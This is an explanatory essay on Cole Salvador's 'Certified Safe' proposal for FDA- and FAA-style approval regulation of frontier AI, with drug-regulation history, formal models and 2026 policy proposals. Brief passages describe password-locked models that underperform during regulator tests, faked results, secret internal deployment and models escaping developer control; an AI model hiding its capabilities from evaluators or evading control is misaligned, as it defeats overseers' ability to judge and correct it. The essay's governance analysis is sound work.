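# Cole Salvador's use of FDA-style approval regulation as a model for frontier AI

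## What is FDA-style approval regulation, and how did it reach Salvador's report?

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring US companies to get a regulator's permission before they train or release the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Salvador, then an undergraduate at Harvard College, published it that August with funding from the University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory. The people he thanks for comments include Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Ezell and Carpenter had just written *An FDA for AI?* (2024) together.

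Salvador proposes a form of approval regulation, in which a firm must test its product and may proceed only if a regulator approves it based on the results. He took most of his procedure from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves new aircraft designs, but the history he tells and the theory he relies on come from drug regulation.

### How a drug gets approved

A firm with a promising compound first tests it on animals to learn how it affects the body and at what dose it becomes toxic. A drug must have Investigational New Drug status before it can be tested on people in the United States, so FDA oversight begins long before the drug goes on sale.

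Phase I of human trials looks for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test whether the drug is safe and effective in patients, eventually thousands of them. The FDA follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the firm, though Carpenter and Ezell note that it sees the results with less precision. The firm then puts everything it has learned, including manufacturing data, into a new drug application. A team of FDA reviewers has six to ten months to decide. After approval, the agency can still order further trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market.

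Most compounds tested in humans never reach the FDA's reviewers. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), Carpenter and Michael Ting, a political scientist at Columbia, examined records on 16,723 compounds that had reached human testing over about thirty years. Firms had submitted only 2,789 of them (16.7%) to the FDA and had abandoned the rest or left their status unresolved. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the system's cost also comes mainly from the experiments before the agency's decision, and much less from the decision itself.

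### From Elixir Sulfanilamide to thalidomide

Salvador begins his report with events in the summer of 1937, when US law did not require safety tests for new drugs. The S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors already used safely as a tablet or powder against streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, and the company sent out 633 shipments. The mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* in The Scientist.

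Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the remaining stock, and they recovered 234 of the 240 gallons. Their legal basis was the false label, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no authority to recover it.

Congress, which had let a drug bill stall, passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year. From 1938 a firm had to submit evidence of safety before it could sell a new drug. But the application took effect unless the agency objected within 60 days, and the agency could not require proof that the drug worked.

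In September 1960, the firm Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women abroad took for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had started at the agency a month earlier. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch*, its English translations did not match the German studies, and its clinical reports were closer to testimonials than to science. Kelsey sent it back and kept asking for evidence, despite steady pressure from the company, until news of birth defects arrived from Europe. Thalidomide harmed more than 2,500 babies in Germany and 17 in the United States, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

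The drug never went on sale in the United States, but the company had distributed doses during its trials, and Kelsey and her colleagues had to track them down. The FDA's power to block sales had not prevented that distribution. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 required firms to submit a plan for safe human trials before starting them. They also required proof that a drug was effective, and gave the FDA 180 days instead of 60 to review an application.

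A photograph caption in *Certified Safe* identifies Kelsey as the medical officer who discovered the poison in the elixir in 1937 and turned down thalidomide twenty-five years later. The 1937 claim is wrong. Kelsey was then a doctoral student at the University of Chicago and joined the FDA only in 1960, as the agency's biography, *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, confirms. The American Medical Association's laboratory isolated the solvent, diethylene glycol, and Salvador's main text credits it. The FDA then asked Kelsey's professor, Eugene Geiling, to establish which ingredient had killed people, and Kelsey helped with the animal studies that implicated the solvent, according to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*. The FDA went to Geiling because it lacked the resources to run such tests itself, which is arguably the more useful fact for anyone designing a new regulator.

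### Testing tied to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation by two powers that a regulator uses together. It can require a firm to test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and it can use the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step.

A disclosure rule can require testing without giving regulators a veto. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required developers of certain large AI models to report test results to the government, but it did not let officials stop a release because the results were bad. Other rules, such as licenses that require only a fee or paperwork, keep firms out of a market without producing any experimental evidence about their products. "Licensing", the word most people used in the AI debate, is therefore ambiguous, since it can mean requiring an examination,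 which works much like drug approval, or merely requiring registration.

Each power strengthens the other. A regulator who needs particular results to decide has good reason to dictate how firms obtain them, and a firm that needs approval has good reason to comply. The relationship also continues after a drug is approved, because drug companies earn more from new drugs than from old ones, partly because of patents. A company with one drug on the market therefore usually has another application coming and wants the agency to think well of it.

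### What the formal models show

Carpenter has worked out these incentives mathematically, first for the regulator alone. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, treats approval as a problem of when to stop waiting. Trials produce a running total of observed harm,

X(t) = μt + σz(t),

where μ is the true danger of the drug, t is the time spent testing, and σz(t) is random noise. The regulator cannot see μ. It starts with a guess and revises it as results come in, which gives an estimate, μ̂, that grows more reliable with time.

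Approval brings the regulator a political payoff A, which is larger when many patients are waiting and when they are well organized. A regulator who knew the true danger μ would approve whenever it was below δA, where δ is the rate at which the regulator discounts the future. A regulator who has only an estimate should be stricter. In the model, a bad approval is irreversible because a recall does not restore the agency's reputation, and waiting always has some value because it brings more information. The estimate must therefore fall to a barrier somewhat below δA, which rises toward δA as less remains to learn. If δA corresponds to ten injuries a year, for example, an estimate of nine may be too high for approval after one small trial but low enough after several large ones.

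Some drugs never reach the barrier, so the regulator can in effect reject a product without issuing a rejection. A less comfortable result is that a regulator who has handled many applications from a company is less uncertain about its next one and tends to approve it sooner, even when the company's safety record is somewhat worse than average. Large firms can therefore have an advantage that looks like the result of political influence even when they have not exercised any.

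Carpenter and Ting let the firm decide how much evidence to produce, whereas in that model the evidence simply arrives. A product has an unknown quality x, between 0 and 1, and the firm knows more about x than the regulator does. The firm can run up to two experiments, each with a public result of success or failure, and at any point it can submit the product or give up. Experiments and submissions cost money. If the regulator approves the product, the firm gains x and the regulator gains x − k. The regulator therefore wants to approve only products whose expected quality is above k, a threshold the firm does not share.

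In an invented example, a strong product has an expected quality of 0.30 and a weak one 0.20, each estimate carries the weight of ten earlier trials, and k is 0.32. Neither product reaches k without testing. One success raises the strong product to 4/11, or about 0.36, which exceeds k, but raises the weak one only to 3/11, or about 0.27. The weak product needs two successes in two attempts to exceed k, at 4/12, or about 0.33.

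Without the regulator, the firm would sell at once, because either product would earn it something and a test would cost money without changing its decision. With the regulator, the test result determines whether there will be any sales, so the test becomes worth paying for. A regulator with a higher bar than the firm's therefore makes the firm test more. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) derive this result formally in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, a draft of a later article. They show that the veto leaves both the firm and the regulator less uncertain about the product, even though neither values information for its own sake.

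But a high enough approval standard will reduce testing, because firms will put forward fewer products. A firm whose weak product fails its first experiment may drop it rather than pay for a second, and Carpenter cites research finding that drug companies develop fewer drugs, and more slowly, as the agency becomes stricter.

The regulator still makes mistakes despite the extra testing. After a single success, strong and weak products have identical public records. If weak products are common, accepting every submission would attract all of them, so the regulator in the model accepts some submissions and refuses others, and it sometimes approves weak products and rejects strong ones. Carpenter and Ting give a real example of each kind of error. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found double the rate of heart attacks and strokes, and an FDA epidemiologist suggested that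 it had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths. A critic of the FDA estimated that the late arrival of a beta-blocker, a heart drug, had caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting find that claim plausible but note that it wasn't based on rigorous statistics.

*Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2010) models how approval regulation affects consumers. People learn how good a drug is partly by taking it, and they are less uncertain when every drug on sale has gone through trials. In the model, they consume more and switch more readily to better products, even if approval does little or nothing to raise safety. This theoretical result runs against the usual complaint that barriers to entry shrink a market. In the draft of the article, however, Carpenter and colleagues caution that they have not counted all the costs and that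 the model alone does not justify creating an FDA for some other product. The model also assumes that experiments are unbiased and that the regulator can observe them. Drug trials come fairly close to that, though firms sometimes have access to parts of trial records that the FDA does not.

### From drugs to an "FDA for AI"

Salvador cites all three lines of work when he defines approval regulation. Under his definition, a firm may not market a product, "or in some cases develop" it, without explicit approval based on experiments that "demonstrate its safety". Both he and Carpenter allow for an approval requirement during development, and the FDA's control over human trials is the obvious precedent.

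The two definitions differ over what the tests are for. Carpenter and Ezell require only that the data inform the regulator's decision, and leave open what the data must show. Salvador's definition requires the firm to demonstrate safety. He adds in a note that the FDA also requires proof of efficacy, but his standard differs from the FDA's by more than that. The FDA weighs harm against benefit, and can approve a cancer drug with severe side effects if it helps enough patients. The regulator in Carpenter's 2004 model likewise approves products that it expects to hurt someone. A firm that must demonstrate safety, and cannot offset harms with benefits, has a heavier burden of proof than a drug company does, unless the regulator quietly reads "safe" to mean "safe enough".

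The comparison between AI and drugs predates 2024. Andrew Tutt argued for "An FDA for Algorithms" in the *Administrative Law Review* in 2017. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and prominent critic of the AI industry, told a congressional hearing in 2023 that he wanted an FDA-like regime to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. Later that year Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop discussed the FDA's lessons for AI at length in *Safe Before Sale*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley also proposed licenses conditional on testing before deployment, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed licensing in Senate testimony.

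Carpenter and Ezell thought most of this relied on "vague metaphors", and doubted that the FDA's approach would suit frontier AI (the most generally capable models of the day) without changes. Salvador had a narrower complaint. He considered *Safe Before Sale* the most thorough treatment so far, but nothing he had found, including that paper, set out the whole procedure: which documents a firm would file, which experiments it would run, and when it would have to stop and wait for an answer.

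## What would the firm have to prove, and which parts come from the FDA?

In Salvador's proposal, a hypothetical agency called the Federal AI Administration (FAIA) approves models. *Certified Safe* places the agency in the Department of Energy, mainly to be concrete. A firm deals with the agency in five phases: ideation, before training, training, "compliance showing and finding", and post-deployment. Each of the first four ends at a gate, which the firm may not pass until the FAIA approves. The agency's silence never counts as approval, whereas it did under the 1938 drug law.

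### One model, from compute report to recall

Suppose a company is planning a new chatbot model. While its engineers are still choosing a design, they talk informally with the FAIA about which features they could later show to be safe. The company then files a compute report, which estimates how many arithmetic operations the training will take. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁶, the scheme covers the model. Otherwise it usually doesn't, though the FAIA can include a model just under the threshold or one with an unusual design. The firm doesn't have to prove anything about safety at this stage. Compute is only a rough proxy for danger, but a firm can estimate it before the model exists, and the report means the regulator doesn't have to review most projects.

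If the company plans to use 3 × 10²⁶ operations, it must apply for a Training Authorization. The FAIA appoints a board of its own senior officials and independent machine-learning experts, which decides how closely to follow the project. The application describes the model's design, training data, planned uses, and training timetable. It also covers safety measures, data center security, and the capabilities the company expects the model to have at set points during training.

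Those predictions get the most scrutiny. Developers can test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. They also know roughly how performance improves with computation, from patterns called scaling laws. Our company might predict a score of 60% to 70% on some test at the halfway point, and it would have to defend that range with data. The predictions determine how strict the safety and security measures must be. A firm that overestimates performance pays for protection it doesn't need, and one that underestimates it risks a pause later. If the board cannot verify the reasoning, the company is unlikely to get the authorization it needs to train.

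During training, the company tests each checkpoint and the FAIA inspects. If the model scores 85% at the halfway point, the company doesn't have to explain why, which may be impossible, but it must revise its predictions. If it now expects a much stronger model, it must also tighten security. The board can stop the run in extreme cases. Salvador's example is a model that matches the best in the world a third of the way through training, with large gains still to come. The board can also pause training if it would not have authorized the run based on the revised predictions.

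The company and the agency write two documents. The Certification Basis lists the requirements the model must meet before release, and the certification plan sets out the experiments that will show it meets them. Salvador does not draft the list for AI, and says an adequate one would probably be longer than his report. As an example of the detail he wants, he cites an aviation rule that emergency lights must have power for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. His AI examples are less specific. A public chatbot might need a low enough rate of harmful answers on a bias test. A model that can browse the internet by itself might have to obey the files that list the pages automated visitors should avoid. The browsing rule would be a special condition, an extra requirement for a novel feature. The FAA set 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380.

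Once the FAIA has accepted both documents and received the finished model, the company runs the experiments. It must try to draw out the model's worst behavior, using whatever methods users will have after release. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model (train it further), the testers must fine-tune it too. The FAIA gets full access to the model. It repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without announcing which ones, and may add its own.

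Failure at this stage seldom leads to outright refusal. The board can ask for more evidence. If it concludes that the model cannot meet a requirement, the company can change the model and repeat a large share of the tests, or apply for a narrower release that the requirement does not cover. Salvador expects some firms to prefer the narrower release.

If the company succeeds, it receives a deployment card stating where and how it may release the model. Any other deployment is illegal. It also receives instructions for continued safety, which require it to report harmful incidents and work with the FAIA to retest the model as new ways of extending its abilities appear. Inspectors check that the company follows the card. The agency can fine the company, suspend or revoke the certificate, or order a recall, much as the FAA grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX in 2024.

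### How the burden is divided

The firm bears the burden of proof, so it cannot release the model if its evidence falls short. But the regulator, the FAIA, also bears a burden because it is mainly responsible for the Certification Basis. The firm has to disprove only the dangers listed there, so if the FAIA overlooks one, the firm can meet every requirement and still have an unsafe model.

Salvador is not quite clear about whether satisfying the Certification Basis guarantees a firm its deployment card. His summary implies that it does. In the detailed scheme, however, the board meets once more to judge the model's readiness as a whole, and he does not say whether it may refuse a model that has passed every item. The meeting adds little unless the board can refuse, but then the firm has to prove something that nobody has written down. A statute would need to settle this.

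The burden of proof also shifts to the FAIA after release. Salvador does not require companies to renew their certificates regularly, so they can keep selling a certified model unless retesting, an incident or an inspection gives the FAIA grounds to intervene.

### What a safety case looks like

Some requirements will be too abstract to check with a single test. For these the firm would have to write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim about a particular setting and period of use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) explain how AI developers could write one, borrowing a method used in six British industries.

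Suppose the claim is that a model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon. One kind of argument that Clymer and colleagues describe would run as follows:

1. Specialists list the ways someone might use the model to make such a weapon.
2. They design safer test tasks that a model would have to manage if it could help in any of those ways.
3. The model fails the tasks, even after training on examples of how to do them.
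4. That training reliably brings out such skills in a model that has them.
5. The model will not gain the skills through updates while it is on the market.
6. The specialists were about as good as real attackers at thinking of methods.

The claim holds only if every step does. The last step is hard to defend, because users may combine the model with software the specialists never thought of.

This argument works only for models that lack the dangerous skill. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in 2026, including some in every major operating system and browser. A firm could not argue that such a model is incapable of helping a hacker. It would have to argue that its safeguards stop hackers from using the skill, or that the model reliably refuses to help them.

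Clymer and colleagues also recommend that regulators review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the firm's safety case. Salvador doesn't assign anyone to write a risk case, so the board has to find the flaws in the firm's argument and then judge it.

### What came from where

Most of the machinery comes from type certification, the FAA's process for approving a new aircraft design.

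| Part of the scheme | Source | Use there |
|---|---|---|
| Gates between phases | FAA | Divide type certification into stages |
| Certification board | FAA | Oversees large aircraft projects |
| Certification Basis and special conditions | FAA | List what a design must satisfy, with additions for novel features |
| Certification plan | FAA | Sets out how the applicant will show compliance |
| Repeating a sample of tests | FAA | Agency pilots fly the aircraft to check the applicant's data |
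| Data-center certification | FAA | Approval of aircraft factories |
| Instructions for continued safety | FAA | Instructions for keeping aircraft airworthy |
| Inspection powers, incident registries and fines | FDA and FAA | Let each agency check on firms before and after approval |
| User fees | FDA | Supplied $2.4 billion of its $4.6 billion medical product safety budget in 2024 |
| Model identifiers | FDA | Unique codes on medical devices |
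| Predicted capabilities at checkpoints | Salvador's own | None |

Only two rows in the table come from the FDA alone, and neither is part of the five phases. Salvador suggests user fees to fund the agency but warns that they could give firms influence over it. The FDA's device identifiers are a precedent for labeling models. Labels might help catch a company that certifies one model and releases another, though he doubts they would stop a determined cheat. The FDA's larger contribution is its founding history and Carpenter's theory of why a veto produces evidence, so "FDA-style" describes the reasons for Salvador's scheme better than its procedure.

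The scheme also departs from both agencies by requiring approval before training. It does so because a trained model is in effect a computer file, and a thief who copies it gains nearly everything the firm paid for. The closest precedent, the FDA's control over human trials, applies to a drug that already exists and has been tested on animals. A company applying for a Training Authorization has no model to test, so the board must rely on forecasts instead of the experiments normally used in approval regulation. Salvador allows that a first version of the regime might cover only release, with approval before training added later.

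He also drops the FDA's test of efficacy, presumably leaving the market to judge whether a model is useful.

The FAA settles the requirements and the test plan before testing begins, and the FDA can take up to 30 days to review the plan for each phase of trials. Salvador instead has the firm and the regulator do this work while the model trains, because training takes months anyway. This saves time, but the firm may spend more than $100 million on a model before it knows everything it will have to prove. The regulator could also find it awkward to add a demanding requirement after the firm has spent the money. The informal talks during ideation reduce this problem but don't remove it.

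### Why a firm might cooperate

Salvador argues that AI companies, like drug companies, have reason to behave well because they will soon need another approval. AI companies will need it because rapid progress means a leading model is soon surpassed, rather than because patents expire. A firm could quickly fall behind if the regulator distrusted it and therefore examined it more slowly. He concludes that only extraordinary circumstances are likely to tempt firms to cheat.

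In a footnote he concedes that this works less well in aviation, where success depends less on a steady flow of new designs. He suggests this may explain Boeing's conduct over the 737 MAX, for which it agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a fraud charge. The concession is awkward for *Certified Safe*, which uses the FAA as its main model. If Salvador is right about Boeing, the procedure comes from an industry where the incentive is weak, but its success with AI depends on that incentive being strong, as seen mainly in the drug industry.

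The argument also assumes that firms expect many more rounds of approval. Salvador notes elsewhere that firms would be most tempted to secretly use an uncertified model internally when extremely valuable AI seems close. A firm that believed its next model would put it permanently ahead would have little reason to care about later approvals. The incentive could therefore be weakest for the models that worry Salvador most.

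### Liability reverses the burden

Under negligence law, a company can release a product without asking for permission. If the product causes harm, the injured person must prove that the company was at fault. Uncertainty therefore favors the company, whereas under approval regulation uncertainty keeps the product off the market.

Salvador gives three reasons why liability would not be enough for frontier AI. Developers understand their models so poorly that a victim would struggle to prove negligence. The damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the developer owns, so liability would not deter it in proportion to the harm. And courts are unlikely to penalize developers for following standard industry practice, which gives them little reason to invent better safeguards. He leaves open whether legal reform could fix these problems, and would keep liability as a supplement.

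Legislators are still arguing over how much liability there should be. In April 2026, Anthropic opposed an Illinois bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic supported another bill that would have developers publish safety plans and create a system for reporting catastrophic risks to legislators. Publishing a plan requires much less of a developer than proving to a regulator that the plan works.

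### Who must prove what in the 2026 proposals

Anthropic has also proposed federal rules. Its June framework would let the government block or delay dangerous releases, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic (2026) would apply the rules to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Salvador's threshold, but only if the developer also has more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

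In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. Independent evaluators, whom developers could pay, would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine the developers and their models. If they found an imminent risk covered by the bill, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

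The government could then block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A judge in Washington would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

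This is nearly the reverse of Salvador's scheme. The company must submit to evaluation, but the government has to prove the danger, and if the evidence is inconclusive, the release goes ahead. The word "imminent" makes the government's task harder, since a model could be able to help with an attack long before anyone could show that an attack was near. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under current law. He also considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

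Anthropic's chief executive went further the next month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Like Salvador, Amodei would let the government intervene before a model is finished. But officials would have to spot the danger and act in time, whereas under a Training Authorization the company has to ask permission before training. The waiting period would give evaluators time to work, but would not by itself oblige the company to prove anything.

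According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Such evaluators may well produce evidence a regulator would want, but the accord is voluntary, so it does not require a company to get a favorable evaluation before releasing a model.

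## Are AI models enough like drugs and aircraft to be regulated this way?

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that drug approval depends on, which the FDA did not create alone. The regulator knows which product it is approving and which firm is responsible. It can tell whether the firm has run a test and whether anyone is selling an unapproved product. There are few enough firms to monitor, and doctors, insurers and hospitals help monitor them. The tests also measure risks that specialists already understand, and the lack of such understanding is a large problem of its own for AI. Carpenter and Ezell call it an empirical question whether frontier AI meets these conditions, and allow that the answer could change.

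Salvador answers many of their points in *Certified Safe*. He lists 13 challenges and gives each one a rough grade.

| Grade | Meaning | Challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | Approval regulation needs much more work to succeed | Undeclared deployment; listing all the requirements; showing that a model meets them; decay of the compute threshold; delay and cost to US developers |
| Blurry | Nobody can yet tell how serious the problem is | Faked test results; neglected safety and security measures; putting numbers on risks; hiring experts |
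| Shallow | Almost certainly solvable | Secret training runs; too many firms; burdens on small firms |
| Ungraded | None given | Other kinds of regulation might work better |

The grades are Salvador's own judgments from August 2024, and some of them rested on facts that have since changed.

### What exactly would the regulator approve?

A drug molecule stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, so researchers can pool results from thousands of patients who took it.

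An AI model is less stable than a drug or an aircraft. Customers can fine-tune it, and other firms can build it into scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools or attempt a task many times. Either change can give the model new abilities. Carpenter and Ezell ask when a modified model becomes a new product that needs its own approval. The answer also affects what a regulator can learn from accidents, because dangerous advice from one fine-tuned version may or may not be a reason to worry about the original and its other versions.

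Salvador would regulate the model itself and leave the products built on it to other rules. A firm would tell the FAIA before fine-tuning a certified model to fix a safety problem. If the change was significant, the firm would repeat a sample of the tests, usually while the model stayed on sale. This could work for a model that runs only on the company's servers, but it would work much less well for an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Salvador would set separate requirements for open release, but thousands of users could still alter their copies without telling anyone, and a recall order would not retrieve those copies.

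The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA's methods fit applications better than the general-purpose base models they are built on. A tool that ranks job applicants, for example, has a definite purpose and affects an identifiable group of people, so a regulator can check whether it picks good candidates and whether it discriminates. A base model isn't limited to one purpose or group, and the institute doubts that anyone could list its possible harms in advance. It would at least require developers to document their base models, and it suggests looking to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. The institute had made much the same argument in January 2024 in *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a memo on a meeting of experts who did not always agree.

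Salvador replies that a thief can steal a newly trained model before anyone has built an application on it. The developer's engineers can also use it inside the company, where a regulator of applications would never see it. Such a regulator would also usually have too little access to the base model to judge its safety.

The risks of model theft and internal use show that regulating applications leaves gaps, but not that FDA-style testing can fill them. A government could address theft by requiring secure data centers, without judging how the model behaves. Internal use is a better argument for approving the model itself, because the model could do harm before there was any product to review.

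### How many firms and models would there be?

Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with a few large firms, though they say nobody has proved it. Salvador expected frontier AI to be such an industry, citing forecasts that the cost of training a leading model would rise to $1 billion by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032. Developers released a new generation of models every one to two years, so he expected the whole industry to start no more than a few projects a year.

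Small numbers would also make the agency easier to staff. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts, but only about 5% of people with doctorates in AI work in government.

The compute threshold is supposed to keep the number of regulated models small. Salvador took his figure of 10²⁶ operations from the since-revoked Executive Order 14110. No known model had passed that threshold in 2024. The AI Now Institute objected that the order's threshold therefore exempted every system in use, and that a system's risks depend on where and how people use it. Salvador exempted existing models because he wanted to regulate the next generation.

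He did worry that the threshold would decay. Research he cites found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months as algorithms improve. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If both trends continue, the cost of training a model with a given level of ability falls each year by a factor of

2^(12/8) × 2^(12/24) = 4.

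According to *Certified Safe*, a model with the abilities expected at the threshold cost more than $150 million in 2024. That cost would fall roughly fourfold a year, to $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. A single advanced AI chip cost around $30,000 at the time, so the regulator could end up supervising anyone who owned a few chips.

The regulator has reason to raise the threshold as cheaper computing brings more firms over it, but also to lower it as better algorithms let dangerous models stay below it. Salvador suggests several tiers, from simple reporting for smaller models to full certification for the largest, and would let the agency move the threshold as it learns.

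So far the problem has been worse than Salvador described. He expected the largest new models to exceed 10²⁶ operations, and later, smaller models to gradually match their abilities. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Unless the FAIA had used its discretion to include them, some of the world's most capable models would have needed no Training Authorization. The 10²⁵ threshold that Anthropic proposed in June might cover more of them, and the proposal's revenue and spending tests would exempt most small developers.

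Releases have also come faster than Salvador assumed. Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) reports that the model, released on November 18, 2026, was Google's fourth in seven weeks. If each release counted as a new product, Google alone would have filed about as many applications in those seven weeks as Salvador expected from the whole industry in a year. But the four models may not have come from four separate training runs, since developers often make several models from one base, and Salvador allows that a small change to an existing model might not need a full certification board.

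### Who can see the tests, and who can see the model in use?

A drug trial is hard to hide because it involves hospitals, patients and outside statisticians. Selling a drug secretly is also hard, partly because insurers pay only for recognized products from licensed providers. But an AI company can test or use a model without any outsider knowing.

Salvador draws a warning from Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with "defeat devices" that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. When regulators asked about discrepancies, the company gave them false technical explanations. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told the regulators the truth.

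An AI developer could attempt something similar with a password-locked model, which performs like a weaker model until someone enters the password. If the FAIA repeated the developer's tests on such a model, it might get the same misleading results. Salvador hopes that regulators will be able to verify what data and how much computation went into a model, and so confirm that they are testing the model whose training they supervised.

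Boeing's conduct over the 737 MAX shows that a company can avoid a requirement by getting it waived, without faking a test. According to *Certified Safe*, Boeing persuaded the FAA in 2014 to exempt the aircraft from a requirement on crew alerts, and hid what it knew about unsafe systems. The FAIA could be more vulnerable to this than the FAA because it would at first have to negotiate much of each model's Certification Basis with the firm, whereas the FAA starts from thousands of detailed written conditions.

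Salvador is confident that regulators could detect secret training runs because few data centers can handle one, the spending is hard to hide, and cloud companies could check who their customers are. He also relied on a rule in the 2023 executive order that made large data centers report their location and capacity. That order has since been revoked, so Congress or a new regulator would have to create a similar rule.

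Undeclared internal deployment is harder to detect, and Salvador grades it deep. After a supervised training run, a company could copy the finished model and let its engineers use it before certification. His main remedy is to protect and reward whistleblowers, like the employee who exposed Volkswagen. He notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, awarded whistleblowers more than $500 million in 2021.

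Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. In May, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticized the sample size and framing of a survey of model use inside the company. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied heavily on unpublished evidence, only some of which Anthropic had shared with the reviewers.

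METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers.

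Outsiders can study internal use in some depth when a company lets them. A regulator with legal powers could insist on access and use confidential evidence in its decisions, as the FAA does with aircraft designs, but independent scientists would have trouble checking decisions based on that evidence. AI also has little comparable to the second check that doctors and insurers provide on drugs. The AI Now Institute points out that they can refuse to recommend or pay for a drug when the FDA's review is not rigorous enough.

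Even the FDA has trouble getting firms to finish their testing after approval. Carpenter and Ezell quote a 2014 study by Moore and Furberg of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies and had submitted another 8 for review. These companies presumably expected to bring more drugs to the FDA, so wanting to stay in its favor was not enough to make them finish promptly. Salvador's scheme also relies on testing after release to find dangers that the first round missed, and it allows much less time for this, since a model may be obsolete well before five years have passed.

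### What the aviation record measures

Salvador supports his choice of the FAA by saying that American commercial aviation has had two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year, but the accident table he cites ends in 2022.

The figure leaves out the accidents most relevant to type certification. One 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Foreign airlines were flying them, so the deaths do not appear in American airline statistics. But the FAA had approved the design, and in both crashes flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading.

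In January 2025, an American passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The accident would make an updated version of Salvador's figure look much worse, but it is weak evidence about type certification, because the problem was keeping aircraft apart in crowded airspace rather than the jet's approved design. It may still count against the FAA, which also runs air traffic control.

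Airline safety depends on trained pilots, maintenance and traffic control as well as certification. The death rate reflects all of these together, so we cannot infer from it how safe AI would be with a certification process but few equivalents of the other safeguards.

### How much delay is tolerable?

The most common objection to an FDA for AI is delay, which is not among Carpenter and Ezell's conditions. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that the Trump administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only after they were "proven safe", like drugs. In reply, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a typical drug with AI models that "come and go in just 10-15 months". It argues that the FDA is too cautious because people blame it for harmful drugs but not for the deaths of patients waiting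 for a drug to be approved. Because one model can be used in medicine, cybersecurity and many other fields, delaying its release could slow progress in all of them.

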